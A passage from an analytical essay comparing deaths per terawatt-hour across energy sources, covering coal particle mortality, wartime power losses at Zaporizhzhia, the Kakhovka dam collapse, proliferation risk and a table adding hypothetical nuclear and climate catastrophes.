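The type of particle may also matter. Most calculations treat all fine particles as equally harmful, but Henneman and colleagues found in 2023 that those from American coal plants carried about twice the mortality risk of fine particles in general. They attributed 460,000 deaths among Americans aged 65 and over to coal plants from 1999 to 2020. Those plants produced around 36,000 TWh, so the rate is about 13 deaths per TWh, lower than the published European figure even though the particles were deadlier than expected. Deaths fell steeply over the period as plants closed or installed filters. The global range of 93 to 224 deaths per TWh is therefore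 a poor guide to a modern, well-filtered plant, just as the average record of all reactors is a poor guide to a new one.

### Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine shows why an accident record is a poor guide to wartime risk. Russian forces seized the plant, Europe's largest, early in the 2022 invasion. Its six reactors no longer generate power, but they still need electricity to keep their fuel cool (Al-Monitor, *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link*, 2026).

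The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's main power line has been out of service since March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). On 25 November the plant lost its last remaining line, reportedly because of military activity, and with it external power for the 28th time during the war. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that the plant had enough diesel for more than 10 days, and that a delivery of 100 tonnes around the start of December was reportedly the first since March. Engineers could repair the line only after the International Atomic Energy Agency had arranged a local ceasefire. Power returned on 5 December after eleven days on generators, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). An earlier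 outage, which ended in September, lasted 18 days, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

Twenty-eight power losses since February 2022 is about one every two months. In the imaginary plant used earlier to explain probabilistic safety assessment, about 1 power loss in 25,000 led to a meltdown if the generators failed independently. At that rate, the total risk of a meltdown from 28 losses is about 1 in 900. If fighting disables both backup generators in 1 outage out of 50, and there is still a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power in time, the total risk is about 1 in 18.

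Zaporizhzhia's risk is probably much lower than the second figure. The plant has more than two generators, and its fuel has cooled for years, which gives operators more time to respond. A release would also contain almost none of the short-lived iodine-131 that caused thyroid cancers after Chernobyl. But war makes failures less independent, since the same fighting can cut the power line, block fuel deliveries and keep repair crews away. Engineers can count outages and measure fuel stocks, but they cannot estimate from such data how likely a ceasefire is to fail.

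Deaths per TWh would also be a poor measure of an accident there, because the plant can kill people even while it produces no electricity. Its own rate would be infinite, so analysts would have to spread the deaths over the output of other reactors or of earlier years.

At their recent average output, the world's 415 reactors produce about 2,700 TWh a year. To raise nuclear power's death rate to the published rate for gas, attacks would have to kill an average of about 7,400 people a year. This could mean one attack every eight years that kills 60,000 people, or one every 200 years that causes a spent fuel fire and kills 1.5 million. An attack that deadly every eight years is hard to believe after seven decades of nuclear power, but one every 200 years is harder to dismiss, because that period is much longer than the record and will include wars that nobody can predict.

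### The Kakhovka dam

In June 2023, during the war in Ukraine, the Kakhovka hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper river collapsed after an apparent explosion. The dam was in Russian-controlled territory, and its reservoir held about 18 cubic kilometres of water. Russian and Ukrainian officials together reported fewer than 100 deaths, but the Associated Press found that hundreds had died in one occupied town.

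Our World in Data's hydropower rate ends in 2021, so it doesn't include Kakhovka. The rate is 1.3 deaths per TWh, mostly because of Banqiao, and adding 1,000 deaths would raise it by only about 0.007. Kakhovka's toll was low partly because much of the land downstream was thinly populated and many residents had already fled the war. An attack on a dam above a large city could be far deadlier.

The two Ukrainian cases are also connected, because the Kakhovka reservoir supplied cooling water to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. After the reservoir drained, the plant had to rely on its own pond and newly drilled wells. Separate tables of hydropower and nuclear accidents would not show this kind of connection.

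### Sabotage and nuclear weapons

A saboteur can invalidate the usual safety calculation by attacking several barriers at once. Analysts can work out how much damage an attack would do, but not how often people will attempt one, because that depends on politics and on how well guarded the plant looks. A "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread stolen radioactive material, would probably cause more panic and contamination than deaths.

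The link between civilian nuclear power and nuclear weapons could matter far more. Enrichment plants make reactor fuel but can also make material for bombs, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. If civilian nuclear power worldwide raises the annual chance of a war that kills 100 million people by 1 in 13,500, the expected toll would be about 7,400 deaths a year, which would bring nuclear power level with gas in deaths per terawatt-hour.

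I know of no reliable way to tell whether the true increase is ten times larger or practically zero. It could be small because several countries built their bombs in dedicated military facilities, and because civilian programmes bring international inspectors who might catch a secret weapons programme. The risk also depends on where a facility is built, which an average per terawatt-hour doesn't show. Another reactor in France, which has had nuclear weapons since 1960, would hardly change the risk, while a first enrichment plant in a country with hostile neighbours might change it a lot.

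### Adding catastrophes to one side or both

The last table adds one imaginary catastrophe for nuclear power and one for fossil fuels. The nuclear catastrophe is a disaster that kills a million people once a century, or about 3.8 deaths per TWh. The fossil fuel catastrophe is a 1% chance that climate change kills a billion people, or 10 million expected deaths. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If emissions continue at that level until 2100, and the expected deaths are divided equally among all the tonnes emitted, the catastrophe adds 2.3 deaths per TWh to coal and 1.1 to gas.

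| What the rates include | Nuclear | Gas | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates | 0.03 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Nuclear disaster only | 3.8 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Climate catastrophe only | 0.03 | 3.9 | 27 |
| Both catastrophes | 3.8 | 3.9 | 27 |
| Both, plus Bressler's central estimate | about 6 | 117 | 253 |

Adding only the nuclear disaster gives nuclear power a higher death rate than gas. Adding both catastrophes makes the rates equal again, although the exact tie is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. A nuclear disaster once every 50 years would make nuclear power's rate clearly higher than that of gas, and a 5% chance of the climate catastrophe would make it clearly lower. The last row depends much less on either choice, because it adds the heat deaths that Bressler expects even without a catastrophe.

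Coal's ranking as deadlier than nuclear power is more secure. Even without counting climate change, a nuclear disaster that killed a million people would have to happen about once every 15 years for nuclear power to match coal's published death rate.
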